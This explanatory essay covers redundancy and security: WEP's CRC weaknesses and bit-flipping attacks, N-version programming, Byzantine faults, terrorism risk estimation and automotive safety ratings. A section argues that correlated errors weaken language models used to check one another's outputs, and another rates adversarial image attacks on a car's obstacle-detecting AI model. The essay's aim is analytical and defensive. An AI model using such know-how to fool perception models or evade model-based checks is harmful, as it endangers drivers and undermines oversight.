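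| | Rate | CRC |
|---|---|---|
| Server sends 10 | 001010 | 011 |
| Attacker's change | 100000 | 010 |
| Pump receives 42 | 101010 | 001 |

The pump computes 001 for the new rate and accepts it. The same flipped bit that the CRC caught as noise now gets through.

This also works if the server uses a stream cipher, which encrypts a message by XORing it with a secret stream of bits. With the keystream 110100101, the server transmits 111110110. The attacker XORs this with 100000010 to get 011110100. The pump then removes the keystream and is left with 101010 001, a rate of 42 with a valid CRC. The attacker never learned the key, the original rate or the original CRC. (Common versions of the 32-bit CRC also mix in a fixed constant, but it is public and the attacker can cancel it out.)

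### The case of WEP

Wi-Fi's first security protocol, Wired Equivalent Privacy (WEP), attached a 32-bit CRC to each message and encrypted both with the stream cipher RC4. In 2001, *Intercepting Mobile Communications*, by Borisov, Goldberg and Wagner, showed that anyone could alter WEP messages in the way just described, although preventing tampering was one of the protocol's three main goals. According to cypherpunks.ca's *Message Authentication in WEP*, a lower layer of the Wi-Fi protocol already had a CRC to catch noise. The second CRC therefore added little protection against noise, and a CRC cannot protect against tampering.

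An attacker could also use the weakness to read messages. Wi-Fi access points had the key and forwarded traffic to the internet, so an attacker could change the destination address in an encrypted packet to one they controlled. The access point would then decrypt the packet and deliver it there. The attacker also had to keep another checksum correct, in the packet's address header. Borisov and colleagues found several ways to do this, including guessing repeatedly, because the access point silently ignored wrong guesses.

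Another of their attacks used an error check to recover the message. Computers that use TCP, a protocol for reliable delivery, acknowledge a packet only if its TCP checksum is correct. An attacker could flip two bits 16 positions apart in an encrypted packet, update the CRC to match and watch for an acknowledgement. The TCP checksum stayed valid only if the two original bits differed, so each packet revealed whether they did. After enough packets, the attacker could work out nearly the whole message.

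Manufacturers were already selling WEP with longer keys, but these did not help, because none of the attacks involved guessing the key. The three researchers eavesdropped passively with ordinary wireless cards. They thought altering traffic would be harder, since someone would have to rewrite a card's internal software. But one person could do that work and share the result with everyone else.

Replacing WEP's CRC with another public checksum, however complicated, would not have prevented forged messages. An access point tested a computer's right to join the network by sending it a random challenge unencrypted and checking the encrypted reply. An eavesdropper who recorded both could XOR them to recover the keystream, then use it to encrypt new messages with correct checksums. This attack works with any checksum that anyone can compute, linear or not, as long as receivers accept a reused keystream,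 which the Wi-Fi standard required them to do.

### What a key adds

A message authentication code (MAC) is a short tag that the sender computes from the message and a secret key. The receiver, who has the same key, recomputes the tag and compares the two. Someone without the key can alter a message but cannot compute the tag for the new version, even after seeing many earlier messages and their tags. Borisov and colleagues recommended a MAC in place of WEP's CRC.

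An attacker can still guess a tag. A random guess at a 32-bit tag has about a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of being right, the same as the chance that random corruption passes a 32-bit CRC. But an attacker, unlike noise, can keep trying different tags on the same message. At 1,000 guesses a second, trying every 32-bit tag would take about 50 days, while trying every 128-bit tag would take far longer than the age of the universe. Designers who have room only for short tags can block a sender after a few wrong guesses.

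A message authentication code (MAC) is slightly worse than a cyclic redundancy check (CRC) at detecting errors caused by noise. A good CRC catches every one-bit error, whereas a MAC behaves like a random function and could miss one. Koopman and colleagues make this point about cryptographic hash functions, which designers choose for how thoroughly they mix the bits. The difference is negligible with a long tag, and a network can use both.

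A MAC does not show when a message was sent. An attacker who recorded yesterday's genuine order to run the pump at 42 can resend it today, unless the message includes a counter or the time. A MAC also gives no protection once the attacker has the key. On most WEP networks, all users shared the same key. Borisov and his co-authors knew of graduate students who had extracted such a key from their computers just to use an unsupported operating system on the network.

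### Three units and a vote

Suppose a pump has three controllers and follows the majority, and each controller fails in 1% of infusions (*p* = 0.01). If they fail independently, the probability that at least two fail in the same infusion is 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³, or about 0.0003. With voting, the pump fails about 34 times less often than it would with a single controller.

In practice, some failures have a common cause, such as overheating or a bad power supply, that affects all the controllers at once. If 10% of each controller's failures are of this kind, the pump fails with probability 0.001 from common causes and about 0.00024 from separate ones, or 0.0012 in total. That is four times the probability calculated by assuming independent failures, and common causes account for four-fifths of the total. Adding two more controllers would reduce the total only to 0.0010.

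If the three controllers run the same program, a malicious message that makes one of them compute a wrong dose does the same to the others. All three then vote for the wrong dose, so they protect against this attack no better than one controller would.

### Different programs with the same mistakes

One remedy is N-version programming, in which separate teams write different programs for the same task and the programs vote. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification and were told not to discuss the work with one another. The programs had to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The researchers accepted each program only after it passed 200 tests, then ran it on a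 million random inputs.

Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, when about 126 would have been expected if their failures had been independent. On two of those inputs, eight programs failed.

The students had made similar mistakes in the same difficult parts of the problem, although nobody had attacked the programs or copied code. Four of them compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct in theory but goes wrong in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. The researchers considered the specification clear on these points. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group also made several mistakes that others shared.

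Knight and Leveson warned that their result applied to one small problem and might not extend to others. They concluded only that N-version programming may be less reliable than predicted by calculations that assume the versions fail independently, not that it was useless. Some supporters of the technique objected to the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused these critics of misdescribing their work.

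Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify the assumption that programs fail independently in systems that must almost never fail. By the rule of three, a developer would need three billion runs without a joint failure to show with 95% confidence that two programs fail together less than once in a billion runs.

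### When redundancy and diversity help against attackers

Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, show that redundancy can still improve security, but that its value depends on the attack. Their example is the internet's 13 root name servers, which help computers find the addresses of websites. The service is meant to continue if even one server survives. Destroying all 13 buildings takes nearly 13 times as much work as destroying one, and the same is true of guessing the servers' passwords if each has its own well-chosen one. But if the servers share a hidden flaw that lets an intruder in, breaking into all of them takes little more effort than breaking into one.

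Redundancy can even help the attacker. If corrupting one server is enough to corrupt the others, having 13 gives the attacker 13 chances. Extra copies also make secrets easier to steal. If a hospital keeps copies of patients' records on three servers and each independently has a 1% chance of a break-in, the chance that an intruder gets the records is about 3%. Secret sharing reduces this risk by splitting a secret so that an intruder needs several pieces to recover it. Backups are of little use if the intruder can delete them along with the originals.

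Littlewood and Strigini describe three ways to make redundant parts fail differently. Separation keeps the parts away from shared causes of failure, for example by using different power supplies or programming teams that do not talk to each other. Forced diversity makes the parts different, for example by requiring different algorithms. Tailored diversity chooses those differences so that each part is strong where the others are weak.

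They explain the advantage of tailoring with two intrusion detectors, programs that watch a network for signs of attack. Let θ_A(x) and θ_B(x) be the probabilities that detectors A and B miss a particular attack *x*, and let Q_A and Q_B be their averages over all attacks. Then the probability that both miss the next attack is

P(both miss) = Q_A Q_B + cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance is positive if A and B tend to miss the same attacks. It is negative if each tends to catch the attacks the other misses, in which case the pair does better than two independent detectors would.

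Suppose half of all attacks arrive by email and half through a website. Detector A misses 2% of email attacks and 18% of website attacks, or 10% on average. Assume that detector B's misses are independent of A's within each type of attack. If B has the same miss rates as A, 1.64% of attacks get past both detectors. If B's rates are reversed, only 0.36% do. Multiplying the average miss rates would give 1% in either case.

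These figures assume a fixed mix of attacks, but the attacker chooses the mix. With two similar detectors, an attacker who uses only the website gets past both 3.24% of the time, twice the average. With complementary detectors, either route succeeds 0.36% of the time, so the attacker gains nothing by choosing between them. This is a strong argument for tailored diversity, although an attacker may still find a particular website attack that both detectors always miss. Littlewood and Strigini advise measuring detectors separately for each type of attack. Most tests they knew of gave only averages, which cannot show whether two detectors complement each other.

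### Units that tell different lies

A simple vote works if every receiver gets the same answer from each unit. But a faulty unit can give different answers to different receivers. A worn circuit, for example, can do this by accident when it produces a voltage between the levels for 0 and 1, which one receiver reads as 0 and another as 1. An attacker who has taken over a unit can do it deliberately. Computer scientists call such arbitrary behaviour a Byzantine fault, after a 1982 paper by Lamport, Shostak and Pease about generals who must agree on a plan even though some are traitors.

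Protecting against Byzantine faults takes more units than protecting against crashes. Suppose a hospital keeps drug orders on *n* servers, up to *f* of which may be faulty. Doctors sign and number their orders, so a server cannot forge one, and a nurse who receives two versions uses the newer. Because *f* servers may never answer, doctors and nurses cannot wait for more than *n* − *f* replies. Any two groups of *n* − *f* servers share at least *n* − 2*f* members. If servers can only crash, one shared member is enough to pass the new order from the doctor to the nurse, so the hospital needs *n* − 2*f* ≥ 1, or at least 2*f* + 1 servers. If *f* of the shared members may return an old order instead, the groups must share at least *f* + 1 members, so the hospital needs *n* − 2*f* ≥ *f* + 1, or at least 3*f* + 1 servers.

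For *f* = 1, that means four servers instead of three. Suppose there are only three, A, B and C, and an attacker controls B. A doctor stores an order to lower the rate on A and B while C is slow to respond. When the nurse asks for the order, A is slow, and B and C reply. C returns the old order because it never received the new one, and B returns the old order too, so the nurse has no reason to doubt them. The doctor's signature does not help, because the attacker hid an order and did not forge one. With a fourth server, the doctor stores the order on three and the nurse gets replies from three. The two groups share at least two servers, and at least one of those is honest and returns the new order.

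This reasoning assumes that nobody can tell a slow server from a dead one. If the network delivers every message within a known time, the nurse can wait for A, and 2*f* + 1 servers are enough as long as messages carry signatures. Without signatures, agreement takes 3*f* + 1 servers even on such a network. If delays have no limit, no deterministic protocol can guarantee that the servers ever reach a decision, even if just one of them might crash. Practical protocols with 3*f* + 1 servers therefore usually assume that the network may be slow for a while but eventually recovers. They may stall while it is slow, but the honest servers do not contradict one another. A hospital that relies on a known maximum delay saves *f* servers, but an attacker who can delay messages may then be able to defeat the protocol.

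For random faults, engineers can base *f* on failure rates. If each of four servers independently has a 1% chance of failing in a given week, the chance that two or more fail is about 0.06%. Against an attacker, choosing *f* = 1 assumes that nobody will control two of the four servers at the same time. This is hard to believe if all four run the same operating system or accept the same administrator's password, or if an intruder can take over one server, stay hidden and work on the next for months. The mathematics is still correct in these cases, but the hospital no longer meets its conditions.

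### Language models that check one another

N-version programming stayed mostly within safety-critical industries because *N* programs cost about *N* times as much as one. According to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), language models have made programs so much cheaper that people have started generating many versions from a single specification. This removes much of the objection about cost, but the versions can still share mistakes. If one model writes them all, they are probably less independent than the programs that Knight and Leveson's students wrote.

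Using models from different companies may help less than one would hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models picking at random among three wrong answers would agree a third of the time. Models with the same developer or architecture had more errors in common, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they shared neither. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) also found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable, and that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them. Newer models have since replaced those in both studies, so the 60% figure may no longer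 be accurate.

Correlated errors make one model a less effective check on another. Suppose a hospital has two models turn doctors' notes into pump orders, and a pharmacist looks at an order only if the models disagree. Each model is wrong 5% of the time. If their errors were independent, and they gave the same wrong answer in a third of the cases where both were wrong, about 0.08% of orders would be wrong without anyone noticing. Now suppose that 90% of notes are easy and each model gets 1% of them wrong, while 10% are hard and each model gets 41% of them wrong. Each model is still wrong 5% of the time, but both are wrong on 1.7% of notes. If they give the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases, about 1% of orders are wrong and unnoticed, 12 times as many as with independent errors. An attacker who supplied only hard notes could raise this to 10%.

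The second model still helps, since it reduces unnoticed errors from 5% to 1%. But a check that works differently may add more than a third model would. A fixed upper limit on the dose, for example, does not depend on reading the note, so an ambiguous abbreviation cannot affect it. The limit would miss a wrong dose that falls below it, but a model might catch that error.

Shared errors are also hard to measure by comparing models. Supporters of N-version programming once proposed testing two programs by running them on many inputs and treating every agreement as correct. Knight and Leveson pointed out that this relies on the programs rarely making the same mistake. To find out how much a second model adds, the hospital would need to run both models on notes whose correct orders it already knows and count how often both get the same note wrong. It could not work this out from accuracy alone,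 because two models that are each 95% accurate could share all of their errors or none.

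## Estimating the risk of a deliberate attack

A hospital can test its models on notes for which it already knows the correct orders, but it cannot run a similar test on the people who might attack it. It still has to decide how much to spend on locks, guards and backups, which depends partly on how likely an attack is. Specialists in terrorism risk have argued for years over whether anyone can estimate that probability the way an engineer estimates a pump's failure rate.

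### Threat, vulnerability and consequence

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) breaks an accident into a sequence of events, gives each event a probability and multiplies the probabilities together. Engineers developed much of the method to study accidents in nuclear reactors. A simple version has three factors:

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence.

The threat is the probability of a dangerous event, the vulnerability is the probability that the defences fail if it happens, and the consequence is the loss if they do. Suppose a river reaches a hospital's levee in 1% of years, the levee fails in 20% of those floods, and a failure costs $50 million. The expected loss is the product of the three, $100,000 a year. Strengthening the levee so that it fails half as often would save $50,000 a year, which the hospital can compare with the price of the work.

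The method works well for floods. The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) traces it to forecasts of flooding on the Thames in the nineteenth century, and rates the department's models of floods, earthquakes and hurricanes as close to the state of the art. Even good estimates may be uncertain by a factor of three to ten, but analysts know roughly how large the uncertainty is and can compare old predictions with later floods. Human behavior complicates the calculation, for example when a better levee encourages building behind it and the next flood costs more, but floods do not target the weakest levee as an attacker would.

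The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) used the same method in its 2006 Bioterrorism Risk Assessment, which ranked 28 biological agents by the deaths that terrorists might cause with them. The model was an event tree with 17 stages, including the choice of target, the choice of agent, production, transport and possible interception by the authorities. Experts supplied a probability for every branch. The tree for one agent had 1,184 scenarios, and the largest had 192,928. A typical scenario might have a probability of 1 in 10 billion and kill tens of thousands of people.

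A National Research Council committee reviewed the assessment at the department's request and published its findings in *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008). The committee objected that the tree treated a terrorist's decision as a random event, like a valve that sometimes sticks. If an agent turned out to be far deadlier than expected, the model would raise the number of deaths but not the probability that terrorists would choose it. The committee wanted the analysis to calculate the probabilities of attackers' choices instead of taking them as inputs. It advised the government not to base decisions on the assessment until the department had corrected these and other faults.

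In *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment*, Parnell, Borio and colleagues (2008), all members of the committee, applied the method to the attacks of 11 September 2001. Experts would have given small probabilities to the World Trade Center as the target and to airliners as the weapon, and multiplying them would have made the risk look insignificant. This argument is incomplete, because single scenarios in an event tree usually have tiny probabilities but their sum can still be large. The main difficulty is that an attacker chooses the branches together. If an attack involves four choices with ten options each, experts with no reason to favor any option would give each path a probability of 1 in 10,000, but an attacker who has found the one path that works will take it every time.

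### What the attacker knows

The three factors can also depend on one another. Suppose a hospital has a 10% chance of an attempted burglary next year, and a burglar can get in only through a back gate that staff leave unlocked one night in five. Multiplying gives a 2% chance of a successful burglary. But a burglar who checks the gate first will come on a night when it is open, so the true figure is 10%. *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"* (Cox, 2008) lists this neglect of correlations among the formula's faults. It also notes that the formula's risks for separate targets cannot be summed to get the total risk, and that the scores do not show how best to divide a budget.

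The National Research Council's 2010 review judged the formula "not an adequate calculation tool" for terrorism. It conceded that analysts could in principle still multiply the factors if they estimated each one conditional on the others. In the burglary example, they would set the vulnerability to 100%, because the burglar comes only when the gate is open. But they could not use this method to predict what the burglar would do once the hospital started locking the gate.

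Publishing an estimate of attack risk can make it wrong or make it come true. In *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, Brown and Cox (2011) imagine that a defender's experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood. An attacker who sees the ranking avoids the top two, because the defender may have prepared for them, and the bottom two, because they probably would not work. The top two attacks now have a probability of zero. A different attacker, unsure what would work, might trust the experts and use whichever attack they consider most likely to succeed, so that any ranking would come true, even a random one.

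Secrecy does not solve the problem, because attackers can do their own research. In another of Brown and Cox's examples, an attacker can choose plan A or plan B, and everyone agrees that A has a 30% chance of success and B a 60% chance. A successful attack kills a million people. The defender can either reduce the deaths to 100,000 for one plan and leave the other alone, or reduce them to 200,000 for each plan. The attacker seems certain to choose B, so the defender concentrates on B and expects 60,000 deaths.

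Now suppose the attacker can find out beforehand whether B would work. There is a 60% chance that it would, in which case the attacker carries it out. Otherwise the attacker uses A, which succeeds 30% of the time. Concentrating on B now leaves 180,000 expected deaths (0.6 × 100,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 1,000,000), while protecting against both plans leaves 144,000. The estimates of 30% and 60% were correct, but the defender didn't consider what the attacker could learn before choosing a plan.

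Weaker research might not change the attacker's choice. If the attacker could learn only that B's chance was 40% or 80%, and A's was 25% or 35%, B would always be the better plan, and the defender should concentrate on it after all. When the defender does not know how much an attacker can learn, Brown and Cox recommend robust optimisation. The defender lists every set of attack probabilities that fits the known facts, works out the worst expected loss for each possible defence across those sets, and chooses the defence for which that loss is smallest.

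### The case for expert estimates

Brown and Cox were replying to *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, a 2010 paper by Barry Ezell and four co-authors that defended expected loss as "a useful first-order indicator" of terrorism risk. Ezell's group argued that every probability depends on what the analyst currently knows, whether it concerns a terrorist, an earthquake or a reactor, so attacks need no separate kind of probability. In a later letter, Ezell added that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know, and that toy examples do not show that the critics' methods would work on a national scale.

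DHS (2008) had made a fuller case in its response to a draft of the committee's review, supported by a note from Ezell and one of his later co-authors. The department denied that its model ignored intelligent adversaries, since the experts had discussed terrorists' aims and decisions before giving their probabilities. It also criticised the committee's alternative models, in which attackers always choose the most damaging option. It argued that a biological attack has many steps with unintuitive effects, and that even after ten years of sophisticated modelling the US government could not always predict the results. A terrorist group would probably do worse. A realistic model would therefore need data on what terrorists believe about the consequences, which nobody had.

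The point about the all-knowing attacker is valid, and the committee had partly allowed for it by calling its approach a conservative estimate of risk, not a prediction of what terrorists would do. The department also reported that a simpler analysis had confirmed 75% to 80% of its priorities. That is weaker evidence, since two methods can agree without matching any terrorist's plans.

Both sides made concessions. DHS agreed to explore additional models and budgeted for them. The National Research Council committee accepted that event trees can help focus attention and that its three alternatives might each be inadequate alone. In *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, Brown and Cox (2011) replied to Ezell that analysts cannot account for knowledge they lack, but allowed that the usefulness of PRA depends on how people do it. They had never claimed that modelling an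 attacker's future knowledge was impossible.

It is still disputed whether an expert's numerical estimate of what a terrorist will choose to do is better than a guess. Brown and Cox cite the psychologist Philip Tetlock's finding that expert forecasts of what political leaders and combatants will do tend to be slightly less useful than random guesses. This is a reason to doubt such estimates, although it does not directly test forecasts of terrorists' targets. Bioterrorism has been too rare to provide a good test. Some officials at the Federal Emergency Management Agency, part of DHS, halved the weight of the threat score in some of their grant programmes, from 20% to 10%, so that funding would depend less on assumptions about attackers.

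### One guard and two sites

The committee's alternatives calculate an attacker's best choice instead of asking experts to guess it. An invented game shows how this changes a decision. Two sites are worth 100 and 60 to their owner, who has one guard. The guard stops any attack on the site where he is posted, but an attack on the other site destroys it. In the past, 90% of attacks were on the site worth 100.

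If the owner treated that 90% as a fixed probability, they would always guard the first site and expect to lose 0.1 × 60 = 6 per attack. But an attacker who has watched the guard for a week will attack the second site instead and destroy 60.

The owner can do better by placing the guard unpredictably. Suppose the guard is at the first site with probability *q* on any given day. An attack on the first site then causes an expected loss of 100(1 − *q*), and an attack on the second causes an expected loss of 60*q*. An attacker who knows *q* attacks the site with the larger expected loss, so the owner should make the two equal. Setting 100(1 − *q*) = 60*q* gives *q* = 0.625 and an expected loss of 37.5 at either site. Guarding the first site more often would make the second a better target, and guarding it less often would make the first a better target.

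The calculation assumes that the two sides have directly opposed interests and that the attacker knows the policy but not the day's choice. The second assumption greatly affects the expected losses, as the table shows.

| Guard's policy | Attacker keeps to old habits | Attacker knows the policy | Attacker also knows the day's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always at the first site | 6 | 60 | 60 |
| At the first site 62.5% of the time, at random | 37.5 | 37.5 | 75 |

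If the day's schedule leaks, the random policy is worse than the predictable one, because the first site is sometimes unguarded and the attacker knows when. Randomising also increases the expected loss if the attacker never adapts. An owner who is unsure whether the attacker is watching should randomise only if the probability that they are is above about 58%. Using the game therefore still requires some judgement about the attacker, but the owner has to guess what the attacker can observe instead of which target they will choose.

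The random policy limits the expected loss to 37.5 whatever the attacker wants, as long as the day's choice stays secret. The assumption that the attacker's and owner's interests are opposed is needed only to show that no other policy could do better. If the attacker has a private reason to prefer the second site, the owner can post the guard there more often and lose less. The committee likewise noted that a defender would be better off facing a terrorist with aims other than maximising deaths.

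A government cannot move a stockpile of vaccine every day, as it could a guard. In one of the committee's models, the defender therefore invests first, and the attacker can see those investments. The attacker then chooses the most damaging attack, and the defender uses what it has already invested in to limit the damage.

The US Coast Guard adopted randomised patrols in the port of Boston in 2011, using a program named PROTECT. The program treats more rewarding targets as more likely to be attacked, but allows for attackers' mistakes. Its developers, led from the University of Southern California, reported in 2012 that the earlier, hand-made schedules had busy and quiet days that an observer could learn, unlike the program's schedules. A team of mock attackers also judged the new patrols a better deterrent. These findings are good evidence that the patrols became harder to predict, but they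 do not measure how many attacks the patrols prevented.

### Deterrence and displacement

In the game, the attacker always attacks. Suppose instead that an attack costs the attacker 40, in the same units, and that the attacker gains whatever the owner loses. If the guard is always at the first site, attacking the second brings a profit of 20. Under the random policy, the attacker's expected gain is only 37.5, which is less than the cost, so the attacker does better not to attack and the owner loses nothing. A defence can therefore lower the probability of an attack as well as the damage. This never happens with a mechanical fault, since having a spare valve does not make the first one less likely to stick.

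Deterrence also depends on what attackers believe. Brown and Cox suggest that defenders might reduce threats by revealing credible information about their research and countermeasures. They also claim that, in the example of plans A and B, the risk is lowest when the attacker can research both plans thoroughly, because there is a 28% chance that neither would work and the attacker would not attack. This is true of the number of attacks but not of the expected deaths, because every attack that does take place succeeds. Without any defences, the expected toll is 720,000, compared with 600,000 if the attacker can do no research.

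Brown and Cox criticise a US law that protected infrastructure owners from losses after a terrorist attack, because it gave them less reason to make their sites resilient and so may have left more attractive targets. Flood insurance may also make owners careless, but it does not make heavy rain more likely.

Displacement happens when a defence moves an attack elsewhere. Before the owner of the two sites hired a guard, the average loss per attack was 96. In the static estimate, the guard reduces this to 6, a saving of 90, but the saving is only 36 once the attacker moves to the second site. If the second site belonged to somebody else, the first owner would see no further losses and might consider the guard a complete success. Levees can displace floods too, but engineers can calculate where the water will go without having to predict an attacker's choice of target.

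Records of past attacks may not show how harmful displacement will be. Brown and Cox illustrate this with invented data for two types of attack. In their example, the defender sees only the totals, but the attackers know who carried out each attack.

| | Success rate of type A | Success rate of type B |
|---|---|---|
| Elite attackers | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary attackers | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
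| All attackers | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Type B is easier for both groups. Type A looks about four times as dangerous in the totals only because ordinary attackers made nearly all the type B attempts. The defender relies on the totals and strengthens the defences against type A. If everyone then switches to type B and each group's success rate with it stays the same, the share of all attacks that succeed rises from 29% to 49%.

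### Where counting attacks works

Some attacks are common enough that their risk can be estimated by counting them. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 small clinics, and last year 200 of them lost data to extortionists who tried every internet address they could find. The rate is 2%, give or take 0.3 percentage points for chance. If an average claim costs $150,000, the insurer needs $3,000 a year from each clinic to cover its claims. It does not need to model the extortionists' decisions. They are intelligent and choose their methods, but they do not care which clinic they hit, so for any one clinic the attack is much like a random fault.

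This works as long as there are many similar targets and next year's attackers behave much like last year's. It does not work for a clinic that treats a head of state, because the 2% figure contains almost no information about people who specifically want that patient's records.

The average can also hide a common cause. Suppose the 10,000 clinics use the same records program, and in one year out of 50 an attacker finds a flaw in it and hits them all. The long-run rate is again 2%, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and $1.5 billion in a bad one, instead of about $30 million every year. There is an 82% chance that its last ten years of records contain no claims.

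Crime statistics have a similar limit when used to predict the effect of a defence. Suppose a town has 1,000 houses, half of them with burglar alarms, and 20 burglaries a year, only four of them in houses with alarms. A house with an alarm has a 0.8% chance of being burgled in a year and a house without one has a 3.2% chance, so a single owner may be right to buy an alarm. But if every house gets one and the burglars still break into 20 houses a year, the rate is 2% for every house. If burglars give up and the number of burglaries halves, the rate is 1%. We can't tell from the original figures which will happen.

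Past frequencies are least useful when attackers start doing something new. Brown and Cox quote an evaluation of a DARPA crisis-forecasting system that aimed for 80% accuracy. The evaluators found that a naive model based mainly on recent events and facts such as a country's population could nearly reach that target. A model that only projects the recent past can be right most of the time and still miss every outbreak of conflict.

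Insurers also cover terrorism, for which they have few past claims. RMS (2011), which sells risk models to insurers, uses game theory to estimate the likelihood of different targets and methods, so its probabilities come from a model of the attacker, as the committee wanted. RMS reported that these estimates had been highly consistent with actual attacks and plots, but it was assessing its own product. Even if it is right, a model that correctly predicts which targets terrorists prefer can still be wrong about how often they will attack.

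Qi and colleagues prefer worst-case modelling of attacks on AI systems to probabilities from historical data, because attackers keep changing their methods. This is sensible for a targeted attack on one valuable system. But a company that receives thousands of crude, automated attempts a day can still count how many succeed and use that count to decide how many people it needs to deal with them.

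## Analysing one system for accidents and for attacks

Carmakers need both kinds of estimate, because the same electronics can fail by accident or be attacked. They use the standard ISO 26262 (second edition, 2018) for hazards from faults in a car's electronics, and ISO/SAE 21434 (2021) for attacks on them.

Suppose a car uses an AI model to detect obstacles in camera images. On a clear motorway, at 120 km/h, the model wrongly reports a stationary lorry, and the car brakes as hard as it can with another car 20 metres behind. Both standards can rate the harm this could cause, but they consider different factors. The ratings below are illustrative, and a carmaker would need traffic data and tests to defend them.

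### Rating the accident

Under ISO 26262, engineers perform a hazard analysis and risk assessment. They list the malfunctions a system could have and the driving situations in which each would be dangerous, then rate each combination for severity, exposure and controllability. As *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) explains, severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (fatal injuries), and exposure from E0 to E4 according to how often the situation occurs. Controllability, rated up to C3, describes how hard it is for an average driver to avoid the harm.

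A collision at motorway speed can kill, so severity is S3. Many cars spend more than a tenth of their driving time on motorways, so exposure is E4. The driver behind has a gap of 0.6 seconds, which is less time than most people need to react, so controllability is C3. These ratings give Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) D, the most demanding of four levels. In effect, the standard's table adds the three numbers. A sum of 10 gives level D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A, while lower sums require only ordinary quality management. An analyst who counted only the time when another car is following this closely might choose E3 and arrive at level C.

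An ASIL sets how rare a malfunction has to be. Engineers determine it by assuming that the malfunction happens and working out how bad it would be, so none of the three ratings describes how often the model will report a lorry that isn't there. At level D, random hardware faults must not cause the hazard more than about once in 100 million hours.

### Rating the attack

The equivalent process in ISO/SAE 21434 is a threat analysis and risk assessment. Its scale for harm to people follows ISO 26262's severity ratings, as *Identification and Verification of Attack-Tree Threat Models in Connected Vehicles* (2022) notes, so the S3 collision has a "severe" impact, the highest of four ratings. Analysts then rate feasibility, which is higher when an attack takes less effort. The standard does not use a probability here because a motivated attacker carries out a step as soon as they have the means,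 according to *Attack Feasibility*, a glossary entry by itemis, which sells software for such analyses.

Suppose an attacker on a bridge makes the model report a lorry by projecting an image onto the road. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (Breier and Hou, 2026) lists the standard's example points for five factors. A total of 0 to 13 means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. The table applies these points to the attack before and after somebody publishes a tool that generates a working image for this car.

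| | Before the tool | After the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to six months: 17 | Up to a week: 1 |
| Expertise | Expert: 6 | Proficient: 3 |
| Knowledge of the item | Restricted: 3 | Public: 0 |
| Window of opportunity | Easy: 1 | Easy: 1 |
| Equipment | Specialised: 4 | Specialised: 4 |
| Total and feasibility | 31, very low | 9, high |
| Risk value (1 to 5) | 2 | 5 |
| ISO 26262 level | D | D |

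The tool raises the security risk from 2 to 5 although nobody has touched the car. The ASIL stays at D because the tool does not change how severe the crash is, how common motorway driving is or how quickly the following driver reacts.

Breier and Hou calculate a similar change for an attack that uses an electromagnetic pulse to disturb a car computer while it checks a software update. The attack scores 27 points (very low feasibility) for the first attacker, but 11 (high) for someone who follows the published procedure. Breier and Hou therefore recommend rating such attacks from the start as if the attacker had a published procedure to follow, unless evidence shows that every attacker would have to repeat the preparatory work. This is sensible because cars can stay in use for well over a decade, although it will overrate attacks that nobody ever publishes.

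Feasibility ratings also depend on who the attacker is. The same physical attack gets 0 points for window of opportunity if the car's owner carries it out, and 10 if a stranger has to remove a part and put it back unnoticed. The standard offers two simpler rating methods, but Breier and Hou show that both rate the feasibility of every attack requiring physical access as very low. Extracting a key shared by a whole fleet through an open debugging port therefore gets the same rating as extracting a key from a well-tested security chip.

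In *SoK*, Kühr, Hamad and colleagues (2024) used ISO/SAE 21434 to rate published attacks on vehicle cameras and the software that processes their images. Thirteen attacks reached risk level 4 or 5. Some, such as blinding a camera with a strong light, needed only standard equipment and little skill. The ratings account for expertise, equipment, system knowledge and the attacker's distance, but not elapsed time, which is the factor that changed most in the braking example.

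### Putting the attacker into the safety rating

Another approach is to include attackers in the ISO 26262 rating itself. Lisova, Čaušević and colleagues, in *A Systematic Way to Incorporate Security in Safety Analysis*, do this for an electronic accelerator that speeds up a car unexpectedly on a highway. Considering only accidental faults, they rate the hazard S3 and E4, and they rate controllability C1 because the driver can brake, use the clutch or turn off the engine. These ratings give level B. But an attacker might disable the brakes first, which raises the controllability rating to C3 and the result to level D. They also mark the severity "S3+", since a remote attacker could affect many cars at once.

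This method corrects an error in the C1 rating, which assumes that the brakes still work even though an attacker can stop them working. But the higher level also brings a stricter limit on random hardware failures, and Lisova and colleagues acknowledge that a lower failure rate does not help against malicious faults. They suggest basing that limit on the accident analysis alone and using the attack analysis to change the development methods. Adding an attacker also could not raise the rating of the false braking, because it is already at level D, the highest on the scale.

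### When nothing is broken

ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, but the braking model could report a lorry because the van ahead has a life-size photograph of one on its doors. No component has failed, and the program is running as its developers wrote it.

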